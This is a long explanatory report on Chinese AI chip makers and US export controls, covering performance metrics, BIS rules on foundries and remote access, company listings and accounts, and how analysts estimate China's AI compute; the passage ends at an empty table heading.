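# Chinese AI chip makers and export controls: how domestic chip production is tracked and what it means for compute governance

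## The chips, their makers and the export controls

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers train a model on thousands of these chips at once, then use more of them to run the finished model for users. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China. It has since added restrictions on the machines, memory and manufacturing services that Chinese firms need to make equivalent chips.

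Huawei and a group of smaller Chinese firms design and sell AI chips despite the export controls. The number and quality of the chips they can make affect whether the controls work and whether governments can steer AI development through hardware. No public register records either, so outsiders estimate them from company accounts, product launches, shipment counts, factory models and dismantled chips.

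### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip does its calculations on the compute die, a rectangle of silicon that carries billions of transistors. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the usual standard of comparison, has one compute die of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two compute dies side by side.

A compute die has little room to store numbers, so the model's parameters sit next to it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory dies with thousands of fine vertical wires running through it. The short distance and the number of wires let data reach the compute die many times faster than from ordinary memory. Compute dies and HBM stacks share a base with very dense wiring. The whole assembly is called the package, and it is what a buyer means by "a chip".

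Several kinds of company help make an AI chip. A designer draws the circuits, and is called fabless if it has no factory of its own. A foundry then prints the design onto wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across that each yield dozens of large dies. TSMC is the largest foundry, Samsung runs a rival foundry business in South Korea, and SMIC is the most advanced foundry in mainland China. Foundries sort their technology into process nodes named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Most leading AI chips are made at 7 nanometres or smaller.

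The memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM, and CXMT is the leading Chinese company trying to compete with them. Finally, a packager joins the dies and memory and tests the result. TSMC packages many of the chips it makes, but a designer can also send its dies to an independent packaging company, which US rules call an OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"). A foundry that hands over bare dies may never learn what the finished package can do, which led to several of the rules described below.

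### The Chinese makers

| Company | Founded | Owner or main backer | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend chips) | 1987 | Its employees, through a shareholding scheme | None |
| Cambricon | 2016 | Founder Chen Tianshi; grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Shanghai STAR, 2020 |
| T-Head | 2018 | Alibaba | Parent: New York and Hong Kong |
| Kunlunxin | 2021, as a separate company | Baidu | Applied to Hong Kong, January 2026 |
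| Hygon | 2014 | Sugon, a supercomputer maker | Shanghai STAR, 2022 |
| Moore Threads | 2020 | Founder Zhang Jianzhong, former head of Nvidia's China business | Shanghai STAR, December 2025 |
| MetaX | 2020 | Founders from the US chip designer AMD | Shanghai STAR, December 2025 |
| Biren | 2019 | Founder Zhang Wen and investment funds | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Enflame | 2018 | Tencent | Applied to Shanghai STAR, January 2026 |
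| Iluvatar CoreX | 2015 | Investment funds, including Centurium Capital | Hong Kong, January 2026 |

The STAR Market is the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Huawei is by far the largest company in the table and sells AI chips alongside phones and network equipment. T-Head began by supplying the data centres of its parent, the online retailer Alibaba, and Kunlunxin began by supplying those of its parent, the search company Baidu. Every company in the table relies on another company's foundry, or at least on chipmaking machines that other companies build.

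### Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. If the chip supports several lengths, the highest product counts. The operations must be "dense", meaning that the chip does every multiplication without skipping any. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for tables in which half the entries are zero and the chip can skip them, but that figure isn't used to calculate TPP.

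The H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP.

For the Ascend 950DT, Huawei gives a figure of about 1,000 trillion:

1,000 × 8 = about 8,000 TPP.

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, about half as many as with 8-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 again comes to about 15,800.

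Analysts who want to add up different chips convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's performance by that of the H100. One Ascend 950DT is about 0.5 H100e. The unit is useful for comparing countries' stocks of computing power, but it is based on paper specifications and doesn't account for software, breakdowns, electricity use or how quickly chips exchange data. It also depends on the number format used. A chip that gains no speed from shorter numbers scores twice as high in a 16-bit comparison as in an 8-bit one, because the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit.

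Memory speed is probably the biggest omission from the H100e measure. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To produce each fragment of text for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 billion bytes. The H100's memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the chip can produce at most about 48 fragments per second, however fast its compute die is. A chip with the same TPP but half the memory speed could produce at most about 24, yet it would also count as one H100e. The difference narrows when a chip serves many users together, because it can read the parameters once for all of them.

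### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They also cover chips made outside the US, such as those from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, if the plant relies on American equipment or software, as every advanced foundry does. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers may not send controlled goods to without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019.

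**Finished chips.** The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed but had slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and a year after the first rule its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test. The main test became a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, with a second test for smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. The 950DT's is also well above it, so no foundry that uses American tools may make that chip for Huawei without a licence.

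The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China, to stop chips from reaching China through them. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS also loosened the controls with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials review applications to sell some chips to China case by case.

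The October 2022 rule covered both advanced chips and the machines for making them. BIS reasoned that China could hardly produce chips above the threshold without US technology, software and tools. Later rules covered more equipment. In December 2024, for example, BIS added further machines and the software keys that unlock certain design and manufacturing programs, and claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment.

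**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** The same December 2024 package, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), brought HBM under export controls for the first time. Until then, Chinese designers could buy HBM from South Korea and have it packaged with their own dies. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones, covering memory, machines and related software.

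A foundry has to know what it is making to tell whether it needs a licence, but its customer may lie about the chip. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign. By January 2025 it considered this too weak. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still cross the performance threshold. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company build it into a more powerful package. A contract might bar even a foundry that did its own packaging from studying the design file. BIS called the danger "not hypothetical", citing persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

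Its answer was the foundry presumption. Any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below now counts as a controlled AI chip until someone shows otherwise. BIS chose tests that a company can check without trusting the designer: a foundry knows its own process node, and the packager can report the number of transistors. There were three ways to rebut the presumption:

- The designer was on an approved list of 33 companies, among them Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, or counted as "authorized" because it had its headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country and agreed to have its orders reported to BIS. Companies with a Chinese parent could not qualify.
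- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that the transistor count was low enough.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies did the packaging and confirmed the count.

The limit was 30 billion transistors across all the dies in a package. For packages without HBM, it was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a package could hold about 330 square millimetres of silicon under the 30 billion limit, less than half the area of an H100 die.

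This exception let foundries go on making phone processors and other ordinary chips for Chinese customers. A modest AI chip could also qualify, because transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. The H100 has almost 200 TPP per billion transistors, and at that rate a chip with 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the 4,800 threshold. Such a chip would still have needed a licence, since meeting the transistor count removed only the presumption, but the foundry would again have had to rely on what its customer told it.

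Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent over the internet the chips it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley attributes this to guidance that BIS gave in January 2009 and repeated in 2014, which said that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips lawfully and let a Chinese developer train models on them.

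### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that opening with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It published the rule on 19 November 2026, effective the same day, with comments due by 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The text refers to AI chips as "super intelligence" chips throughout because an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

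**Data centres.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the hardware and does not treat renting its computing power as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that directly or indirectly provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is under such an embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case.

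The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. That is 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, which is small for AI training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. That cluster has about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Two separate sites that each gave Chinese customers the use of 500 H100s would stay below the threshold, at 7.9 million TPP each, but together they would exceed it if they were linked. The firm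 advised companies to consider sending BIS comments on both the threshold and the method for totaling TPP.

If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. Data centres that already provided this much computing power before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to pick what each visitor sees, are exempt. Morrison Foerster also noted that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers, so some operators may face questions about those deals too.

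Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

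**The AI Diffusion Rule.** The new rule formally repeals most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued late in the Biden administration. The framework would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions depending on the destination, and would have controlled the export of some AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS never enforced the framework and had announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. The new rule removes the control on weights but keeps two parts of the framework: an exception for companies that are developing or producing chips outside the embargoed countries, and the worldwide reach of US authority over foreign-made chips.

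**Foundries and packagers.** The most direct change for Chinese chip makers is to the foundry presumption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, describes the scheme that the change was meant to stop. A Chinese investor sets up a front company in Southeast Asia, splits a design so that each chip stays under the transistor limit, and orders the chips from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. Confirmation by the foundry or an approved packager no longer rebuts the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in China, another country of concern or one of the five added countries. Such a designer can now rebut it only by getting approved itself. A company with a Chinese parent cannot get that approval, so it needs an export licence for every advanced chip it orders abroad, whether or not it is an AI chip.

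TSMC immediately halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only without HBM or advanced packaging, and a competitive AI chip requires far more. TSMC will also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders that come through intermediaries in Europe or Japan. Publicly, TSMC said only that it would comply with applicable rules.

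Another source told Reuters, whose report the newspaper carried, that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which they did so. Samsung also stopped some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that named Baidu's Kunlun chip business and TikTok's parent ByteDance as Samsung's Chinese customers. Only part of their supply stopped, and nobody has confirmed how much. The halt also affected phone processors. One industry source expected Washington to license those eventually, but thought the wait alone could disrupt production considerably.

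## What listings, fundraising and company accounts show

Chinese designers' accounts partly show how far each depended on the halted orders at TSMC and Samsung. Few designers had to publish accounts until late 2025. Between December 2025 and September 2026, five sold shares to the public, and each had to disclose its finances first.

### The run of listings

Moore Threads was the first to list. It sold shares at 114.28 yuan each, valuing the company at 53.7 billion yuan, and began trading on 5 December 2025. The official review took 122 days, according to *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025), and no other STAR Market applicant that year moved from acceptance to committee approval faster. About 4.8 million investors entered the lottery for shares, and about 33,600 won any.

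Moore Threads' share price rose 425% on the first day of trading. A week later the company was worth more than 380 billion yuan, according to 环球网's *沐曦股份上市在即,能否复刻摩尔线程“肉签”神话?* (2025). The article also listed a state fund for the AI industry among the buyers in MetaX's offering, which followed within two weeks. The quick listing review and the state fund's purchase suggest that Beijing wanted these companies to have money, but they aren't evidence about the quality of the companies' chips.

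| Company | First day of trading | Money raised | Stated use | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | About 8.0 billion yuan | New AI and graphics chips, working capital | 53.7 billion yuan at the issue price; 171 billion in September 2026 |
| MetaX | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | New AI chips | About 42 billion yuan at the issue price; 198 billion in September 2026 |
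| Biren | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | About HK$5.6 billion | Mainly research and development | HK$97 billion in September 2026 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | About HK$3.7 billion | Mainly research and development | About HK$35 billion at the issue price |
| Enflame | Shanghai, 11 September 2026 | 6.1 billion yuan | Two new chip generations; a project with Chinese suppliers | 61 billion yuan at the issue price; 171 billion after one day |

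In late 2026 a yuan was worth about 15 US cents and a Hong Kong dollar about 13. A broker's note, *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功* (2025), gives the dates for the two Shanghai listings of 2025. 智通財經's *Tianshu Zhixin was the first to break through* (2025) reported that Iluvatar cleared its hearing at the Hong Kong exchange on 19 December 2025. The company listed three weeks later. The Securities Times's *国产AI芯片四小龙齐聚资本市场* (2026) reported that by 10 September 2026 Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren had fallen roughly 40% to 50% from their highs of the year. Moore Threads was still worth three times its issue value.

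Enflame raised 6.119 billion yuan the next day. Chi (2026), in *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies as Enflame Technology lists*, reported that the money would go into the company's fifth and sixth generations of chips. In its draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), Enflame assigned 1.5 billion of a planned 6 billion yuan to the fifth generation, 1.2 billion to the sixth, and the remaining 3.3 billion to joint work with Chinese suppliers on AI chips that use "domestic advanced processes" and on clusters of more than 10,000 cards. Planning to spend that much on creating a secure Chinese source of advanced chips suggests that Enflame did not already have one.

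Several listed chip makers have sought more money from investors. In July 2026 Biren announced the sale of 153 million new shares at HK$46.20 each, a 9.9% discount to the market price, to raise about HK$7 billion. Cao (2026), in *China's Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia*, reported that 60% of the money was for commercialising and mass-producing its next generation of chips. Biren told the exchange that it needed the capital to fill orders on time. Later that month MetaX filed confidentially for a second listing, in Hong Kong, which it hoped to complete by the end of the year, according to people cited in *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026). Cambricon had sought 4.98 billion yuan from a share sale in 2025 to fund chips and software for large AI models and to provide working capital.

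Kunlunxin applied to list in January but was still unlisted in April 2026, when Enflame's prospectus gave stock codes for its listed competitors and none for Kunlunxin. Until Kunlunxin lists, outsiders can see its results only as part of Baidu's.

The five listings and Biren's second sale brought in roughly 32 billion yuan, or about $4.7 billion.

### What a prospectus reveals

A prospectus is better evidence than a product launch because an outside auditor checks the accounts and the company is legally liable for false statements. Enflame's prospectus is unusually useful because it gives both the number of cards sold and their average price. A card is a circuit board that carries the chip, its power supply and its cooling, and an Enflame card generally holds one packaged chip.

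| Enflame | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from cards (million yuan) | 186 | 308 | 856 |
| Cards sold | 21,173 | 21,789 | 64,890 |
| Average price (yuan) | 8,777 | 14,115 | 13,198 |
| Inventory at year end (million yuan) | 261 | 979 | 1,074 |
| Prepayments at year end (million yuan) | 204 | 128 | 388 |
| Tencent's share of total revenue | 33.3% | 37.8% | 83.8% |

Enflame also broke down its costs, and dividing the 2025 figures by the number of cards gives a production cost of about 8,900 yuan each. That includes about 4,700 yuan for direct materials (mainly wafers and memory), 1,400 for packaging and testing, and 2,500 for making the board. The card is fairly cheap to make, and Enflame sells it mostly for running trained models. Counting each one as equivalent to an H100 would therefore badly overstate the company's output.

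The inventory and prepayments are some evidence about supply. Enflame said it orders early and pays much of the price in advance because there are few foundries and memory makers to choose from and they have strong bargaining power. Its prepayments tripled in 2025. Its inventory could cover about 18 months of sales at that year's pace, partly because it had been stockpiling. A designer with that much stock could keep delivering for a while after a foundry cut it off, so its sales figures would understate the damage for several quarters. At the much faster sales pace of 2026, however, the stock would have run down sooner.

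Inventory can also include chips that nobody wants. Enflame had written down about a fifth of its stock by the end of 2025. Its auditor, KPMG, listed the size of these write-downs as one of two matters needing special attention, along with the date on which the company booked its revenue. Cambricon's larger inventory raises the same question. The Shanghai exchange asked the company to explain its prepayments and inventory before the 2025 share sale, and its accountants devoted 14 pages to them in 天健's *关于中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函中有关财务事项的说明* (2025). The inventory was still growing the following March, according to the title of 华泰证券's *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026). A rising stock of raw wafers and memory would suggest preparation for shortages, while a rising stock of finished chips could mean weak demand, so the total alone is weak evidence of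 either.

Enflame was much less open about who makes its chips. The glossary in its prospectus lists eleven suppliers, including a packaging plant in Suzhou and a circuit board maker, but no foundry or memory maker. In its risk statement, Enflame acknowledged that it bought from suppliers outside mainland China and had few to choose from for some materials, design tools and wafer production. If trade restrictions cut one of them off, it might not find an equivalent quickly. MetaX has gone further, acknowledging that US policy already restricts its access to advanced foundries and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

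Statements like these confirm that a company depends on foreign supply but rarely show how much, because it does not have to disclose what share of its wafers comes from abroad. Lawyers also write these statements to protect the company from lawsuits, so they tend to include every danger they can think of. Enflame's profit forecast is a little more informative. The company expected to break even in 2026 or 2027 if international trade conditions did not seriously disrupt its business. It had signed orders and treated demand as more or less assured, so the timing depended largely on what its suppliers delivered and charged. Supply had already affected its sales in 2025, when revenue from complete computing systems fell by two thirds. Enflame said it had limited stock, staff and cash and had prioritized cards for its large internet customers.

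### From revenue to computing power

Most companies publish their revenue but not the number of chips sold. Analysts can estimate that number by dividing revenue by an assumed price and then convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e).

Enflame's figures can be used to check the first step. An analyst in early 2025 who knew the company's card revenue for 2024 (308 million yuan) but only the 2023 price per card (8,777 yuan) would have estimated about 35,000 cards, 61% more than the true number of 21,789. Card revenue grew by 65% in 2024 while the number of cards rose by only 3%, because Enflame had moved to a new and more expensive generation.

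The method is more accurate when the product stays the same. Enflame's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.12 billion yuan, equivalent to about 85,000 cards at the 2025 price. Chi reported that the company's chairman, Zhao Lidong, said it had shipped a total of 160,000 third-generation cards by the time of the listing. Subtracting all the cards sold in 2024 and 2025 leaves about 73,000 for 2026. A somewhat higher price, or some revenue from complete systems, would explain the difference.

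MetaX is a better example for the second step. Its listing announcement, 沐曦股份's *上市公告书* (2025), gives revenue of 743 million yuan for 2024. Most of that probably came from the C500 chip, which entered mass production in February of that year. By the end of June 2025 MetaX had sold slightly more than 25,000 chips in total, and its revenue from 2022 up to that date was about 1.71 billion yuan. That is roughly 68,000 yuan per chip, though the average mixes cheaper and more expensive models and may include some servers.

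EvoKernel Specs' *沐曦 曦云 C500*, an online database, gives the manufacturer's figure for the C500 as 128 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Multiplied by 16, that is a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,048, or 0.13 H100e. The estimate for 2024 then depends on the assumed price:

| Assumed revenue per chip | Chips sold in 2024 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 yuan | 18,600 | 2,400 |
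| 68,000 yuan | 10,900 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 yuan | 7,400 | 960 |

Under the middle price assumption, everything MetaX sold in 2024 had less total computing power than the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train its V3 model that year. Under the lowest price assumption, it had only slightly more.

The result also depends on the measure used. According to the same database, the C500's memory delivers 1.8 trillion bytes per second, more than half the speed of the H100's. Memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user, so 10,900 C500s would match about 5,900 H100s at that task. Buyers who mainly want to run trained models could reasonably value the chip at several times what its H100e figure suggests.

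Extending the calculation to 2026 would be much less reliable. MetaX has since released the C600, which differs in price and performance, and the other designers price their chips differently. In 2025 Enflame spent about 67 yuan making its cards for every 100 yuan of sales. Moore Threads' costs in 2024 were about 29 yuan per 100 yuan of sales, according to *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功*, so the same revenue at Moore Threads may represent far less silicon.

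### What the growth figures leave out

All four of the younger designers that the Chinese press calls the "four little dragons" reported rapid growth in the first half of 2026. These are the figures that the Securities Times collected:

| First half of 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 1,736 | 147% |
| MetaX | 1,324 | 45% |
| Biren | 1,236 | 1,998% |
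| Enflame | 1,120 | 279% |

Biren's growth rate is by far the highest, but its revenue a year earlier was only about 59 million yuan. It added about 1.18 billion yuan, slightly more than Moore Threads, whose growth rate was less than a tenth as high. A low base also inflated the 1,774% growth that Moore Threads reported for the third quarter. That figure implies revenue of about 83 million yuan in the same quarter of 2025, far below its average of about 350 million in the two quarters before. A few large orders can decide whether a quarter is strong or weak at these companies. Enflame counts a sale when the customer formally accepts the goods, and in 2024 it booked 89% of its main revenue in the last three months of the year.

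Comparing each quarter with the previous one avoids some of this distortion, and the growth still looks real. MetaX had revenue of 1.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Moore Threads had revenue of 1.55 billion yuan, nearly twice its average for the previous two quarters. Enflame forecast revenue of 2.3 to 3 billion yuan for the first nine months, so it also expected more revenue in the third quarter than in the first half. Losses have also shrunk. MetaX made a profit of 54 million yuan, excluding one-off items, in the second quarter. Cambricon, which is older and larger, earned 2.06 billion yuan on revenue of 6.5 billion in 2025, according to 华泰证券.

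Much of the chip makers' revenue comes from very few buyers. Tencent accounted for 83.79% of Enflame's revenue in 2025, including cards it bought through server makers, and Enflame's five largest customers accounted for 97%. Cambricon's five largest customers accounted for 88.66% of its revenue. Another chip company, 云天励飞 (2026), cited that figure when it had to justify its own dependence on a few customers.

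Tencent is also Enflame's largest shareholder, with 17.95% after the listing (Deutscher, 2026, *Chinese AI chip developer Enflame raises $912M in IPO*). It may have bought some cards to support its investment, or to have a supplier that the US government could not cut off. But Tencent runs some of the most heavily used online services in China, and it tested several generations of Enflame's products before it ordered on this scale. Its purchases are therefore probably better evidence that the cards work than sales to a local government's new data centre would be, though they are weak evidence that other buyers would choose Enflame. Other internet companies have tested Enflame's fourth-generation products, and Zhao hoped to deliver to them in volume in 2027.

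The four companies' combined revenue for the half-year was about 5.4 billion yuan, or $0.8 billion. Huawei's chip revenue may reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to China Money Network (2026). If Huawei earned half of that by June, the four companies' combined revenue was about an eighth of Huawei's chip revenue. This comparison is rough because the Huawei figure is a press forecast and presumably refers to its Ascend chips. Huawei is unlisted, so it has no prospectus disclosing its prices, unit sales, inventory or prepayments, and its annual report does not give separate accounts for Ascend. Alibaba likewise includes T-Head's results in its own. The most detailed accounts therefore come from the makers that contribute least to China's total supply.

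Money from share sales can pay for engineers, new designs and deposits with suppliers, but it cannot quickly increase the number of advanced wafers that Chinese foundries produce. An industry analyst told the Economic Observer (经济观察报) that those foundries had already allocated nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027 (*海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, 2026). The largest foundry, SMIC, spent $1.09 billion on plant and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, less than before, because some machines take more than two years to arrive. A designer with more cash can outbid its rivals for wafers, but then another designer gets fewer. Biren's HK$7 billion is therefore poor evidence of how many chips it will make, though it is good evidence of how many it wants to make.

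A product manager at a Shenzhen chip company told the Economic Observer (经济观察报) that moving a chip from a foreign foundry to a Chinese one often takes several months. Each foundry has its own design rules, so engineers have to rework the layout, order new masks, wait for a trial batch and get the customer's approval.

### Share prices after the foundry rule

Investors have a strong incentive to work out what the accounts omit, and the November 2026 rule gave them reason to try. On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Enflame's shares fell 20%, MetaX's 14.7% and Moore Threads' 8.3%. On 25 November, Biren's shares fell 24.7% and Iluvatar's 18.5%. Both reached their lowest prices since listing, as did MetaX. Enflame and Iluvatar said their operations were normal.

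These falls in share price don't reliably rank the companies by their dependence on foreign foundries, partly because the exchanges have different trading rules. Shares on the STAR Market can move by at most 20% in a day, so Enflame's fell by the maximum and might otherwise have fallen further. Hong Kong has no such limit, so Biren's larger fall is hard to compare with Enflame's.

According to 经济观察报, the text of the rule had been public since 16 November, and China's commerce ministry condemned it on the 17th. Yet Zhang reported that shares in Moore Threads and MetaX rose on the 18th. Something other than the text therefore probably set off the fall on the 19th, most likely the news that TSMC was stopping orders. ASR Microelectronics, a designer of wireless chips, told investors that day that TSMC had not cut off its supply, so the news was certainly circulating by then. If that news caused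 the fall, the fall is somewhat better evidence of dependence on TSMC than a reaction to the rule itself would have been. Investors had apparently either expected the rule to spare these companies or not understood what it would do.

The fall in MetaX's shares is the hardest to explain. Its C600 reportedly has an entirely Chinese supply chain, from design to packaging, and a person in the industry told 经济观察报 that the company faced little risk of a supply interruption. Yet its shares fell nearly twice as far as those of Moore Threads. Investors may have doubted the claim or worried about MetaX's other products. They may also have expected designers that had used TSMC or Samsung to move their orders to China. MetaX would then have to compete with them for wafers and memory, and could end up with fewer chips or lower profits.

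The size of a fall in a company's share price doesn't show what proportion of its chips is made abroad, either. In September MetaX was worth about 75 times its annualised first-half revenue, and Moore Threads about 49 times. These valuations depend almost entirely on sales that investors expect years from now, so small changes in those expectations can move them a lot. A fall of 20% could reflect the loss of a fifth of all future sales, a delay of a year or two, or investors trying to sell before others do. Investors also rely mostly on public filings, which seldom name the foundry.

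By 1 December, shares in Chinese makers of chip equipment, packaging and memory had risen sharply, as had those of Huawei's suppliers. The packaging company SJ Semiconductor and Huafeng Technology, which makes connectors for Ascend systems, both rose by the 20% daily limit on 30 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Zhao Xi, an investment director in Shanghai, told the outlet that the American restrictions strengthened the case for domestic alternatives. Taken together, the share movements suggest that investors expected the rule to hurt chip designers without factories and help the companies that build, equip or supply Chinese production.

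Huawei is not publicly traded, so investors who want to bet on Ascend have to buy shares in its suppliers. Zhao also mentioned market expectations that output of the Ascend 950 and 960 could rise from tens of thousands a month to more than 100,000, or several hundred thousand. Part of the rally may therefore have reflected hopes about Huawei's production that had little to do with the new rule.

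## What product announcements show, and how they compare with tests

Huawei doesn't publish separate accounts for its Ascend AI chips, but it announces their speed, memory and launch dates, sometimes three years ahead. These announcements are the main public evidence of how good Chinese AI chips are. However, Huawei chooses the figures, and many of them describe chips that don't exist yet.

### From design to daily use

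Engineers design the chip and send the design to a foundry. The foundry makes a small first batch, called first silicon, which the engineers test for faults. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of computing power, assumes that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months, so a fault that requires a new batch can cause a delay of about half a year. The designer then sends samples to large customers, who start adapting their software. Volume production follows, and customers install complete systems in their data centres. The last stage is sustained use, when those systems run real workloads for months without too many breakdowns.

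Roadmaps mostly describe chips that are still in design. In September 2025, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented a roadmap with targets for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while acknowledging that Huawei was still working out some of the chip's specifications (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). "Available" usually refers to the first sales, and "deployed" means that customers have installed the systems. Neither term indicates how well the systems run. Companies use "launch" for almost any of these stages.

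News reports often confuse the stages. Huawei only announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of linked Ascend chips, in 2025. Its first public display was in July 2026, according to *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026). But AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) described it as having come out late in 2025, and quoted a consultant who marvelled that Huawei had improved on it "in just a year". Huawei had also only announced the improved system, which uses chips due in 2027, so the year was the time between two announcements.

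### The Ascend roadmap

The 910C was Huawei's main AI chip in 2025. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same compute dies but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for recommender systems and "prefill", the stage in which a language model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer piece by piece. Huawei plans the same two versions of the 960.

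| Date | Huawei chip | 4-bit operations per second (thousand trillion) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Nvidia chip | 4-bit operations per second (thousand trillion) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
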